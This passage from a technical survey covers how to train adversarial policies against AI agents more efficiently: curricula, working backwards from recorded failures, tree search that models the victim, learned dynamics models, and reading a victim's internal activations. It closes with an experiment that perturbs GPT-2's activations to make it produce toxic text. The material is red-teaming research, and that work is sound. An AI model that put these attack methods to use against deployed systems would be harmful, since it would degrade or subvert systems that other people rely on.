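| Reduction factor | 198 (65–250) | 3,100 (2,100–3,800) |

The savings in time are smaller, because training the predictor also takes time. For driving, random testing took 2.7 hours on average to find a failure, while the predictor took 1.1 minutes after 5 minutes of training, or 27 times less in total. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours, while the predictor took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training, or 61 times less. The method wasn't very sensitive to the number of candidates. With a tenth as many tracks or poses, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure rose to 23 for driving and 173 for the humanoid, still far fewer than with random testing.

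These episode counts leave out the training episodes that the predictor learned from. That is reasonable for a developer, who already has the records, but an outsider would have to generate them. For the humanoid, an outsider would have to run 200,000 episodes, more than the 110,000 that random testing needs to find one failure. For driving, they would have to run 150,000 episodes to save about 1,000.

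A second experiment tested whether the predictor had missed whole types of failure. Uesato and colleagues estimated the agents' overall failure rates by running more episodes from risky starts and correcting for this in the calculation. For driving, this method needed 750 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. If the predictor had rated a common type of failure as very unlikely, the estimates would have varied widely. So in these two tasks, the earlier versions failed in much the same ways as the final one.

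The factors of 198 and 3,100 are weak evidence of how much a curriculum saves an attacker, because they compare a predictor with random testing, which doesn't learn, and the tester makes only one choice per episode. An attacker chooses an action at every timestep, and its from-scratch baseline already learns. The argument about $r$ still applies. Uesato and colleagues point out that the failure predictor is the value function of an adversary that gets a reward of 1 whenever the agent fails. An attacker in a curriculum carries its value function from one victim to the next, so it can learn which situations are dangerous while wins are frequent.

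Their data also confirm that a later version isn't always a harder victim. They measured the failure rates of 50 versions of a humanoid agent from across its training. Reliability went up and down, and the last version was not the most reliable. Someone building a curriculum from checkpoints could run the current attacker against each one and order them by the attacker's win rate.

### Fading out extra rewards, and working backwards

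Instead of weakening the victim, a curriculum can begin with a more generous reward. Trapit Bansal's group trained the robots that Gleave and colleagues later attacked in this way. The reward at timestep $t$ was

$$r_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\, w_t,$$

where $s_t$ is an extra reward for basic skills such as standing and walking, and $w_t$ is the reward for winning or losing, which is zero until the episode ends. The weight $\alpha$ falls gradually to 0, so the agent first learns to move and ends up caring only about the result.

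It is hard to know what the extra reward should encourage an attacker to do. The successful blocker in You Shall Not Pass won by lying on the ground, and a bonus for standing would have trained it to stay upright instead. Fading out the bonus eventually removes this pressure, but by then the attacker may have settled on an ordinary way of blocking. A bonus for signs that the runner is losing its balance would avoid this problem.

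A third kind of curriculum changes where the episode begins. In 2018 Tim Salimans and Richard Chen used a single recorded game to train an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. Their method, called the backward algorithm, starts the agent near the end of the recording and moves the starting point a little earlier each time the agent matches or beats the recording often enough. Suppose an exploit needs ten correct choices in a row, each from three actions. The attacker first practises only the tenth choice, then the ninth and tenth, and so on. If it masters the later choices before each new one is added and picks the new one at random, it needs three episodes on average for its first win at each stage, or 30 across all ten stages. An attacker that started from the beginning and made all ten choices at random would need 59,049 episodes on average for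 its first win.

Researchers have used this idea in adaptive stress testing, which trains an attacker to find the most likely way for a system to fail. The attacker might, for example, control how a pedestrian moves in front of a simulated car. Mark Koren, Ahmed Nassar and Mykel Kochenderfer (2021) first looked for failures in a crude, fast simulator, then used each failure as the recording for the backward algorithm in a more realistic simulator that needs more compute. They report that this took significantly fewer steps in the realistic simulator than running the whole stress test there. The crude simulator plays the role of the weak victim, and the method relies on the car failing in related ways in both simulators.

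Uesato and colleagues tested a simpler way of reusing known failures. They reran each finished humanoid agent from the starting poses that had made it fall during training, most recent first. This took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But one of the five agents had learned to cope with all of those poses, so the search fell back on random testing and took about 220,000 episodes in total. The backward algorithm is more flexible, because the attacker can change its actions when the old ones stop working.

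Working backwards needs a recorded failure and a simulator that can restart from the middle of an episode, restoring the victim's memory if it has any. In Go, the attacker could start a few moves before a capture. KataGo's developer used such positions for defence, and Tseng and colleagues describe this as more sample-efficient than playing whole games against the attacker. However, someone who knows Go has to pick the positions.

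### Runs without a curriculum

No published experiment seems to have measured how many interactions a curriculum saves in training an adversarial policy. That would require training attackers with and without a curriculum against the same final victim until they reach the same win rate. The Go studies only compare one curriculum with another. Gleave and colleagues trained robot attackers without a curriculum, and these often succeeded, so an attacker doesn't always need one.

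More recent papers provide only indirect evidence. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) trains one model to exploit many opponents. It orders the opponents by how close they are to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The paper's reasoning is that a random order would make the model adapt to a wide range of behaviour from the start, which could slow its learning.

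*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) counts training steps for the agent under attack rather than the adversary. A driving agent reached a preset crash rate after 564,274 steps, 40.6 per cent fewer than with ordinary adversarial training, which implies about 950,000 steps for the ordinary method. The reduction is the combined effect of restricting training to dangerous situations that the car can still escape from and choosing which of them to practise on.

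The closest thing to the missing experiment was done with language models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains two models together, one that tries to provoke harmful answers and one that tries to avoid giving them. The attacker normally starts from a checkpoint that has already learned single-message attacks. In a comparison using three random seeds and the same 300 training steps, the attacker started from the base model instead. The resulting defender was less safe, and its failure rate rose sharply on two sets of test attacks. This tests the removal of a curriculum, and it suggests that an attacker with a head start makes a better training partner. But it measures the defender's safety after a fixed amount of training, so it doesn't show how many steps the head start saved.

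For Go, the early part of the curriculum would be fairly cheap to test. Six runs with a budget of 164 GPU-days each, three that include the stages without search and three that face the final network from the beginning, would cost about $24,000 at the assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour. The runs should use the version of KataGo with the passing rule, because the version without it loses to crude play so often that an attacker might not need a curriculum.

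## Planning with a model of the game and of the victim

An attacker trained with a curriculum still has to play a move to learn its effect. An attacker that can predict the next state and the victim's reply can simulate moves first and play only those that look promising.

If both predictions are exact and the game is small, the attacker doesn't need to play at all. Leaving out discounting, the most it can expect to earn from state $s$ onwards is

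$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\Big[r(s,a,a_v) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,a_v)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The attacker starts from the final states, whose results it knows, and works backwards. In each state it averages over the victim's possible replies and keeps the action with the highest average. This gives an exact best response. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) computes one from the game's true transitions and rewards to measure how exploitable a finished agent is. During training, it treats the transitions and rewards as unknown and uses Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from play without a model of the game.

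In larger games the attacker can look at only some of the possible continuations. It needs models of both the game and the victim, and these may not be exact. The rules of Go give the next position exactly. A robot simulator can also serve as the model if the attacker can save its state, try an action and go back, but each timestep simulated for planning then takes as much computation as one actually played. For a physical robot, the attacker has to learn the dynamics from recorded movements. To model the victim, the attacker can run either a stand-in or the victim's own network, which requires grey-box access.

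### Tree search against one particular opponent

KataGo plans with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It repeats these steps, and each repetition is called a playout:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves that are already in the tree.
2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree, add it.
3. Run the network on that position to estimate who will win and which moves are worth trying next.
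4. Use the estimate to update the averages for every position along the path.

In step 1, the search has to choose between moves that have done well so far and moves it has hardly tried. On its own turn at position $x$, it picks the move whose resulting position $c$ has the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated result among the positions explored from $c$ onwards, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for the move to $c$, $S$ is the number of positions explored from a given point onwards, and $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $S(x) = 101$. A move with an average of 0.60, a network probability of 0.5 and 79 explored positions scores 0.66. Another with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and 14 explored positions scores 0.70, so it gets the next playout.

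When the playouts finish, the program chooses its move at random, favouring the moves it explored most. The network later trains to predict how much the search explored each move, so it learns about every move the search considered from a single position in a real game, while PPO learns only from the move the attacker played. This difference is the main reason to expect a planner to need fewer games.

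On the opponent's turns, ordinary MCTS follows the move that looks worst for the player doing the search, which makes it poor at finding exploits. Suppose a trap loses if the victim finds the one correct reply and wins otherwise, and the victim finds that reply one time in ten. Once ordinary MCTS has found the reply, it values the trap at almost nothing, as if the victim would always play it, even though the trap beats this victim 90 per cent of the time.

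Wang and colleagues therefore used a modified search, adversarial MCTS, for their attacks on KataGo. It handles the attacker's turns as usual, but on the victim's turns it samples a move from the probabilities that the victim's own network gives. When it averages value estimates, it leaves out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. Wang and colleagues train the attacker's network only on the attacker's turns, so its estimates for the victim's turns would presumably be unreliable.

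### How accurately to simulate the victim

KataGo's network alone doesn't always choose the move KataGo would play after a search. Wang and colleagues tested three variants of adversarial MCTS that predict the victim's moves with different degrees of accuracy, and proposed a fourth. The last column of the table gives the maximum number of victim queries an attacker with 600 visits could need for one move. The figure for full simulation is for a victim with 4,096 visits.

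| Variant | How it predicts the victim's move | What it models accurately | Victim queries per attacker move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Draws from the victim's network | A victim without search, apart from small differences | 600 |
| Sampling with symmetries | Averages the network over up to eight rotations and reflections of the board | A victim without search | 4,800 |
| Recursive, 100 visits | Runs a short search for the victim | Part of the victim's search | 60,000 |
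| Recursive, full | Runs the victim's whole search | The victim, apart from randomness in its search | 2.5 million |
| Victim model (proposed only) | Draws from a copy of the victim's network, trained further on its games against the attacker | Possibly a victim with search | None, but 600 evaluations of the copy |

The pass attacker, which had trained only against victims without search, shows how much an accurate model of the victim can matter. Using 200 visits and the sampling variant, it won only 15 per cent of games when KataGo used 8 visits, and giving the attacker more visits didn't help. When it simulated KataGo's search in full, it won 88 per cent with no further training, but it needed up to 1,600 victim queries per move instead of 200.

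Against KataGo with 16 visits, the same attacker won only 8 per cent even with full simulation. Its model of the victim was still accurate, so model error can't explain the drop. Either KataGo avoids the mistake at 16 visits, or the attacker's own network, which had never trained against a victim with search, couldn't steer the game towards it.

Training can also make up for an inaccurate model. An older version of the cyclic attacker, trained against victims with at most 256 visits, won all of its test games with full simulation but fewer with sampling. The finished attacker did so well with sampling that full simulation brought no improvement against victims with up to 128 visits, the most that Wang and colleagues could feasibly test. Averaging over symmetries didn't help it either. The attacker trained against the real KataGo with search, so its value network could learn which traps worked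 even when the attacker's search predicted the wrong reply.

The sampling variant still makes some serious mistakes. A Go expert on Wang's team examined ten games that the cyclic attacker had lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In four of them, the attacker could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the stones. In some of these cases, the search had predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend, so an immediate capture seemed unnecessary.

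Partial simulation can correct some of these errors. The attacker lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those nine it had reached a winning position first. The team replayed its last winning position in each of the five games with different amounts of simulated search:

| Simulated victim visits | Positions in which the attacker found the right move |
|---|---|
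| 1 (sampling) | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

If 100 simulated visits had turned three of those losses into wins and changed nothing else, the attacker's win rate would have risen from 82 to 88 per cent. The team chose these positions because sampling had failed there, so the results don't show whether partial simulation causes new mistakes in other positions. A weaker version of the attacker also played full games against KataGo with 8,192 visits. Over 48 games at each setting, its win rate tended to rise with more simulated search, though unevenly.

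When a victim searches more, sampling predicts its moves less accurately, so the attacker may win less often even if the victim is no less exploitable. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from lost games in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had played a losing move. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. More search therefore does make KataGo more robust, but the attacker's win rate alone doesn't show how much of a drop comes from that robustness and how much from the attacker's less accurate predictions.

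### When the extra queries pay off

A count of training games leaves out the victim queries that an attacker makes while planning. In a game with 150 attacker moves, sampling at 600 visits per move can take up to 90,000 victim queries. A victim that plays without search needs only about 150 queries for its own moves, so planning can multiply the victim queries per game by up to about 600.

Whether planning saves computation depends on how expensive a real timestep is. Let $q$ be the number of victim queries used to plan one attacker move, $v$ the number that the victim uses to choose its real reply, and $m$ the cost of simulating one timestep, measured in victim queries. Ignoring the attacker's own network, planning uses less computation overall if it reduces the number of interactions by a factor of more than

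$$k = 1 + \frac{q}{m+v}.$$

| Setting | $q$ | $m$ | $v$ | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, victim without search | 600 | 0 | 1 | 601 times |
| Go, victim with 4,096 visits, sampling | 600 | 0 | 4,096 | 1.15 times |
| Go, victim with 4,096 visits, full simulation | 2,457,600 | 0 | 4,096 | 601 times |
| Go, victim with 1 million visits, 100 simulated | 60,000 | 0 | 1 million | 1.06 times |
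| Very slow simulator, victim without search | 600 | 10,000 | 1 | 1.06 times |

Sampling adds relatively little compute when the victim already searches heavily, because the victim's real moves take most of the queries. Full simulation almost always takes too much compute, because it repeats the victim's search every time the attacker considers a reply. Wang and colleagues recommend partial simulation for future attacks on victims that search with many visits.

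How much adversarial MCTS reduces the number of training games in Go is unknown, because Wang and colleagues didn't train a model-free attacker, or one with ordinary MCTS, against the same version of KataGo. The cyclic attacker shows that planning can work within about a million games, but a control run would be needed to show that planning reduced the number.

### Approximating a best response

Timbers and colleagues use a similar search to estimate exploitability in many games, including ones with hidden information. At the victim's turns their search also queries the victim's policy. In poker, the attacker additionally has to guess the victim's cards. Before each playout, the search draws a possible hand $h$ from the exact probabilities implied by the victim's actions so far:

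$$P(h \mid a_1,\dots,a_k) \propto P(h)\prod_{t=1}^{k}\pi_v(a_t \mid h).$$

The policy also depends on the cards and bets that both players can see. Suppose the victim has a strong hand 20 per cent of the time, and raises with 90 per cent of its strong hands and 15 per cent of its weak ones. After a raise, the probability of a strong hand is $0.18/(0.18+0.12)$, or 60 per cent. The attacker needs to know the victim's policy for this step too, because a raise is weaker evidence of a strong hand if the victim bluffs more often.

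The method needs a list of possible hands that is small enough to store. In Texas hold'em, an attacker that sees its own two cards must consider 1,225 possible hands for the victim. Timbers and colleagues suggest training a faster network to imitate a victim that is slow to run. If the victim gives only actions and not probabilities, the attacker can estimate the probabilities by querying it repeatedly and counting how often it chooses each action.

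In the final version, published in 2022, the attacker came much closer to a true best response than in the 2020 experiments. Against a random player in Leduc poker, it won 98 per cent of the possible amount, up from 86 per cent. Against a player that always calls, it won 97 per cent in limit Texas hold'em and 99 per cent in the much larger no-limit game. Since these victims are so simple, the earlier shortfall must have come from the attacker's training.

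The other games included Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and Scotland Yard, in which detectives chase a fugitive around a map. In small versions of both, Timbers and colleagues could compute the best possible result exactly. The attacker achieved at least 95 per cent of it against a random player, and between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent against players deliberately made slightly worse than perfect. In chess it reached only 90 per cent against random moves.

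In Leduc poker, the attacker also took longer to learn to exploit a player that approximates perfect play after a few rounds of computation than one that always folds. The two players are almost equally exploitable, with exploitabilities of 1.01 and 1.00 respectively.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, at Go. AlphaZero played with 800 visits, but the attacker's search modelled it as playing without search, as in Wang's sampling variant. Without a curriculum, the attacker won about 20 per cent of games against one version and 40 per cent against the other. The version that lost more often to the attacker was the stronger player, winning about 77 per cent of the games between the two.

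Timbers and colleagues report that the win rate rose to around 90 per cent with a curriculum that increased AlphaZero's visits from 1 to 800 in seven stages. Wang and colleagues, citing the same graph, give win rates of 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays between the level of a top-300 human professional and slightly above the best humans.

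This comparison, unlike those in the attacks on KataGo, includes runs with and without a curriculum, but it doesn't show that the curriculum saved training. A normal run lasted 100,000 learning steps, an eighth as many as AlphaZero's own training. If each of the curriculum's seven stages also took 100,000 steps, the full curriculum took 700,000, nearly as many as AlphaZero's training. Each experiment also used about 128 of Google's TPU v4 chips to generate games, so even a single run took a lot of computing power.

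Timbers and colleagues hoped that access to the victim's policy would improve sample efficiency. They compared their attacker with exact best responses and an older search method from poker, but not with a model-free attacker given the same number of games. *Mean-Field Diffuser* comes closer to that comparison. One of its three best-response learners chose actions by looking one step ahead with a learned value function, and the other two used the model-free methods REINFORCE and PPO. All three trained with 50,000 episodes of play, but the paper used them to get the highest estimate of exploitability, not to measure how many episodes look-ahead saves.

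### A quick search in poker

Local best response (LBR), the older method from poker, needs no training. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced it in 2016 for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports that this game has about $10^{161}$ decision points. LBR calculates the probability of each hand the victim might hold, then compares the attacker's possible actions, assuming that both players will only check or call for the rest of the hand.

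Suppose the pot contains $P$ chips and the attacker bets $b$. The victim folds with probability $f$, and if it calls, the attacker wins with probability $w$. The bet is worth

$$fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+b) - (1-w)b\big].$$

With $P = b = 100$, $f = 0.6$ and $w = 0.3$, that is 56 chips. If the attacker would win half the time against the hands that would fold, checking to the end is worth $100 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.3)$, or 42 chips, so LBR bets. LBR finds $f$ by querying the victim's policy once for each possible hand, which takes at most 1,225 queries per bet size.

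The assumption about the rest of the hand makes LBR fast but can greatly reduce its winnings. The table shows how much each method won in limit Texas hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, added over the two seats.

| Victim | LBR | Timbers and colleagues' attacker | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
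| Plays at random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

LBR does slightly better than the trained attacker against the player that always calls, because its assumption about that victim is correct. Against the random player, LBR wins 65 per cent of what is possible, compared with 90 per cent for the trained attacker.

Against a strong program, whether the trained attacker did better than LBR depended on how LBR was set up. Timbers and colleagues' attacker won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a no-limit program from 2016. In earlier tests against the original Slumbot, ordinary LBR had won 522 or 763, depending on which bets it could make. But when it had to check or call until the third round of betting, it won 4,020 and 3,763. A simple search with one hand-written restriction thus won about three times as much as an attacker that took more than 100 specialised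 chips to train. The restriction came from knowledge of poker, and the right one would have been hard to guess in an unfamiliar game.

LBR can also miss the victim's weaknesses entirely. Timbers and colleagues cite a case in which changing the allowed bets took LBR from a loss of 867 to a gain of 46 against the same victim. Both numbers are valid lower bounds on what a best response could win, but the first reveals no weakness. Because LBR is quick to run, a tester can try many settings and keep the highest result.

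*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) uses a similar shortcut in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move simultaneously. It builds exploiters by sampling a few sets of moves from the victim's policy and choosing a good response to them. When the exploiters could use only a few samples, some agents trained by reinforcement learning were less exploitable than one trained on recorded human games. This advantage was less clear against the best exploiters in the paper. A planner that uses few samples may therefore be good enough to find a victim's weakness, but not to determine which of two victims is more exploitable.

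### Learning how the environment moves

When the attacker has neither rules nor a simulator, it can learn a dynamics model, usually a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and the actions. In 2020, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues used a learned model to attack agents that control simulated robots. Their attacker uses the model to find changes to the victim's observations or actions that push the robot towards a bad state. Because it interferes with the victim directly, it is not an adversarial policy in the narrower sense.

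*Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) reports how much data such a model needs. Its victims are teams of cooperating agents, including one in which four agents each control two joints of an ant-like robot. The researchers first let the robot act at random and train a network on the recorded transitions. At each timestep, the attacker looks for a small change to some agents' observations that should bring the next state close to a chosen failure state. On the ant, the attack worked about as well with a model trained for one pass over 200,000 samples as with models trained on a million samples, even for 100 passes.

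By comparison, Gleave's robot attackers each trained for 20 million timesteps, 100 times as many. The ratio doesn't measure how much planning saves, because changing a victim's observations is a much more direct way to make it fail. The data came from random movements, so they describe the robot rather than any particular victim. An attacker could therefore reuse the model against a repaired victim in the same environment without collecting new data.

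An attacker may not need to gather its own data. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) trains a network to model the dynamics from recorded demonstrations, without querying the victim. A second network stands in for the victim. At every control step, the attacker uses gradients through both networks to improve its change to the observation, applies the result to the real victim, and repeats this from the resulting state. It never tests candidate actions in the real environment.

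Both studies measure attacks on observations, so neither measures how many interactions a learned model would save an attacker restricted to its own legal actions. Researchers could measure this by training a planner and a PPO attacker against the same frozen victim until both reach the same win rate, then comparing the timesteps each needed. The planner's total would have to include the timesteps used to learn the model.

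### When the model is wrong

A small error in a dynamics model can grow quickly over several steps. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in a single prediction, and suppose that each step can multiply an existing error by at most $L$. After $k$ steps the error is at most

$$e_k \le \epsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.1$, that is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. Such a model may be accurate enough to plan an exploit that makes a robot fall half a second later, but may not be for one that takes several seconds to set up. Replanning from the real state at every step, as the demonstration-guided attack does, stops errors from building up during play, but the attacker still can't reliably predict far ahead.

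Errors in predicting the victim also compound. If the attacker predicts each reply correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it predicts ten replies in a row correctly with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 60 per cent. For 20 replies, the probability is 36 per cent. An exploit that works against many replies depends less on accurate prediction, which may help explain why sampling was good enough for the cyclic attack.

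Planning also favours moves that the model overrates. Suppose an attacker compares 100 plans that are all worth 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 2.5. The attacker will choose that plan and expect it to work well, although it is no better than the others. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, so extra search can make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues found that the cyclic attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and that more than 600 didn't help and may have hurt. They suggest that its strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead, but errors in its model of KataGo could also explain the result.

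A bad model can waste the attacker's training, but it can't make a safe victim look exploitable as long as the final test uses the real victim. Timbers and colleagues note that an attacker trained with the wrong model of the victim still gives a valid lower bound on exploitability. Checking the result takes relatively few games. If an attacker wins 60 of 100 test games, the standard error of its win rate is about 5 percentage points, regardless of what the attacker predicted.

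## Reading the victim's internal state

A planning attacker runs the victim's network on positions that might come up later. With white-box access, an attacker can also read the victim's action probabilities, its estimate of the result or its hidden activations during the real game. Casper and colleagues gave attackers this information at every timestep of a football game, and some matched a black-box attacker with a tenth as many interactions. It is unclear whether they learned faster or just played with better information.

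### Why gradients stop at the environment

White-box attacks are usually quick because neural networks are differentiable. An attacker who can alter a picture computes how the network's output responds to each pixel, then changes each pixel's value slightly in the harmful direction. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) applied such attacks to agents playing four Atari games.

An adversarial policy can only reach the victim through the environment. Its action $a$ leads to a new state $s'$, which the victim observes before choosing its next action. By the chain rule, the effect on the victim's action probabilities is

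$$\frac{\partial \pi_v}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial \pi_v}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial s'}{\partial a}.$$

White-box access gives the attacker the first factor. The second depends on the environment, and most simulators return the next state without any derivatives. If the attacker picks from a list of actions, such as passing or shooting, the derivative doesn't even exist, because no action lies a tiny distance away from a pass. The attacker would also have to know which victim actions are harmful, and an exploit may take a hundred timesteps to pay off. (With continuous actions and a learned, differentiable model of the environment, gradients become usable again.)

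Casper and colleagues therefore keep ordinary reinforcement learning and add a vector $m(s)$ of information from inside the victim to what the attacker observes. The attacker's policy and value function become

$$\pi_a(s) = f(s, m(s)), \qquad V_a(s) = g(s, m(s)).$$

Reading the victim's internal state takes few extra victim queries, because the victim already evaluates its network at every timestep and the attacker can read the results.

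### What each signal should teach the attacker

An attacker can use the victim's action probabilities to see what the victim is likely to do next. For example, a blocker could read the probability that a runner goes left from its current position instead of estimating it over many episodes.

The value estimate should help the attacker learn its own value function. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's reward at each timestep is the negative of the victim's. If both use the same discount factor $\gamma$, then

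$$V_a(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{a,t}\Big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{v,t}\Big] = -V_v(s).$$

The attacker's value function starts with random weights, while the victim's is already trained. Flipping the sign of the victim's value estimate would give the attacker an estimate of which positions are good for it, long before it has won many games.

This equation holds only if both averages are over games between this attacker and this victim. The victim learned its value function from games against other opponents, so the function may be badly wrong about positions those opponents never reached. An attacker that flipped the sign of KataGo's estimate would have rated its own position as nearly hopeless for most of a game it won with the cyclic attack. *Towards Robust Policy* (2024) warns of a similar problem with attacks that use a value function to choose distortions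 of the victim's observations, and suggests training a better value function from a small number of interactions with the victim.

Casper's attackers don't have to rely on the victim's estimate, because it is only one of their inputs. An attacker could learn that its chances are good when the victim is confident but has a half-surrounded ring of stones. But learning this takes experience, so the estimate probably saves the least training where it is least accurate.

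The attacker also can't count on the victim having a value estimate to read. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) points out that agents use their value functions only in training, so a deployed victim may not include one.

Hidden activations carry more general information about how the victim represents the situation. Gleave and colleagues recorded 20,000 timesteps of a victim's activations against each opponent and fitted a statistical model to those from games with an ordinary opponent. The activations from games with adversarial policies were very unlikely under that model. An attacker that reads activations might therefore notice that it is confusing the victim well before the victim fails. If the victim has a recurrent network, its activations can also reveal its memory.

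### The football experiment

Casper and colleagues tested these ideas in Google Research Football, a simulated game in which each agent controls a team of 11 players. At each timestep, an agent chooses one of 19 actions. It observes a grid of 72 by 96 pixels, with separate layers for the two teams, the ball and the active player, along with the three previous timesteps. Its reward is 1 for scoring, -1 for conceding, and 0.1 for every tenth of the pitch that it advances the ball. Because of this bonus for advancing the ball, the two sides' rewards don't cancel exactly, so $V_a \approx -V_v$ would be an approximation even with accurate estimates.

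The researchers trained 20 victims for 50 million timesteps each. For the first half of training, each victim played against a rule-based program and earned a bonus for varying its actions. For the second half, it played against an agent from the first phase and was penalized for acting randomly. The researchers then froze each victim and trained four kinds of attacker against it with PPO, also for 50 million timesteps.

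| Attacker | What it reads from the victim | p-value against the control |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box control | Nothing | |
| Action and value | 19 action probabilities and the value estimate | 0.00638 |
| Activations | The last hidden layer | 0.00001 |
| Full | All of the above | 0.00002 |

The attackers received this information at the first and last fully connected layers of their networks. The early input lets an attacker combine the victim's signals in complicated ways, and the late input makes it easy to learn simple rules, such as copying the value estimate with its sign flipped.

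All three white-box attackers learned faster than the control and finished with higher scores. The two that read activations did best. After 5 million timesteps, they matched the control's performance after 50 million, which was as long as the victim had trained. This tenfold speedup doesn't apply to the third attacker, which saw only actions and values.

The p-values come from one-sided t-tests of whether each white-box attacker outscored the control. Multiplying the largest by three, to allow for three comparisons, gives only 0.019. These tests support the difference in scores but don't measure the saving in timesteps, which comes from comparing average learning curves at the control's final score. If the control's curve was nearly flat by then, comparing the curves at a slightly lower score would have given a very different ratio. For example, if the control had nearly reached its final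 score after 25 million timesteps, the saving at that level could have been closer to fivefold.

The experiment doesn't show which signal matters most, because no attacker received the action probabilities without the value estimate, or the reverse. The victim computes both from its last hidden layer, so an attacker that reads this layer already has most of the information needed to compute them. This may explain why the full attacker did no better than the one that read only activations.

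The scores are also averages of net points per game, not win rates. The graph's scale runs from −8 to 2, which suggests that some attackers lost heavily during part of their training. Casper and colleagues count as adversarial any policy that is effective at making the victim fail, so they don't require a cycle like the one Wang and colleagues looked for in Go.

### Faster learning or better information?

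In football, both agents act at the same time. The white-box attacker reads the victim's action probabilities for the current timestep before choosing its own action, and it can still do so after training. The learning curves therefore combine any gain in training speed with the advantage of seeing those probabilities before acting. The two effects can be separated in a simpler game.

A penalty taker might shoot left half the time overall but, from any given position, favour one side with a probability of 0.9. A goalkeeper who can read these probabilities only has to learn to dive towards the likelier side, and will then guess correctly 90 per cent of the time. A goalkeeper who can't read them has to learn which side the taker favours from each position, and until then will guess correctly half the time. After 100 penalties, the first goalkeeper could be far ahead. But if they lost access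 to the probabilities, they would drop back to 50 per cent, because they have learned nothing about the positions.

Casper's football attackers may have gained partly in this way. If so, the penalty for randomness would have strengthened the effect, because an attacker can more reliably predict a victim's next action from its action probabilities when the victim acts less randomly.

The two effects have different implications for training time. If the attacker has learned a strategy that works without access, training with access avoids most of the 50 million timesteps a black-box attacker uses. If it relies on reading the victim, the 5 million timesteps produced an attacker that only works with access. Casper and colleagues could have distinguished these cases by replacing $m(s)$ with a fixed, typical value in the final test, much as Gleave and colleagues hid an opponent's position from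 a runner. Better still, they could have continued training without access and counted the timesteps until the attacker recovered.

In this game, however, a black-box attacker could in principle work out anything the access reveals. Both agents observe the state of the pitch, and the victim computes its action probabilities and activations from that state. A perfect black-box player would therefore know how the victim will probably act in every position. The control's lower final score means that it hadn't learned this within 50 million timesteps, or that its network couldn't represent it. An exploit found with access should also exist for a player without it, so the white-box attacker's score is still a lower bound on what a best response could earn.

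That isn't true of every kind of access. The rock-paper-scissors player from the start plays rock half the time and has an exploitability of 0.25. An attacker that saw its sampled action before choosing would win every round and gain 1.0, however well the victim played. In poker, a victim's activations depend on its cards, so an attacker that reads the activations could win a lot of money even from a perfect player.

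### Attacking GPT-2

The second experiment of Casper and colleagues is on a small scale but separates the two effects somewhat better. The victim was GPT-2-small, a language model with 117 million parameters, and the attacker's aim was to make it produce toxic text. Each episode lasts one timestep:

1. GPT-2 writes ten tokens (words or parts of words) without interference.
2. A separate language model turns this text into a list of 768 numbers, which the attacker observes.
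3. The white-box attacker also reads 768 of GPT-2's own activations, taken from its fourth layer at the last token.
4. The attacker outputs 768 numbers, which alter the activations of all ten tokens in that layer.
5. GPT-2 continues the text for 15 tokens, and a classifier scores the continuation for toxicity. The score is the attacker's reward.

Nine attackers that read GPT-2's activations and nine that did not were trained for 150,000 timesteps each. Those that read the activations were ahead at 90,000 timesteps (one-sided p = 0.00193), but the two groups performed similarly by the end.

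The attackers that did not read the victim's internal state caught up, so reading it seems to have given no lasting advantage in the finished attack. The early lead is therefore more likely than the lead in football to reflect faster learning. It was also much smaller than the football lead, and Casper and colleagues call the improvement modest. If they chose the 90,000-timestep mark after looking at the curves, the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

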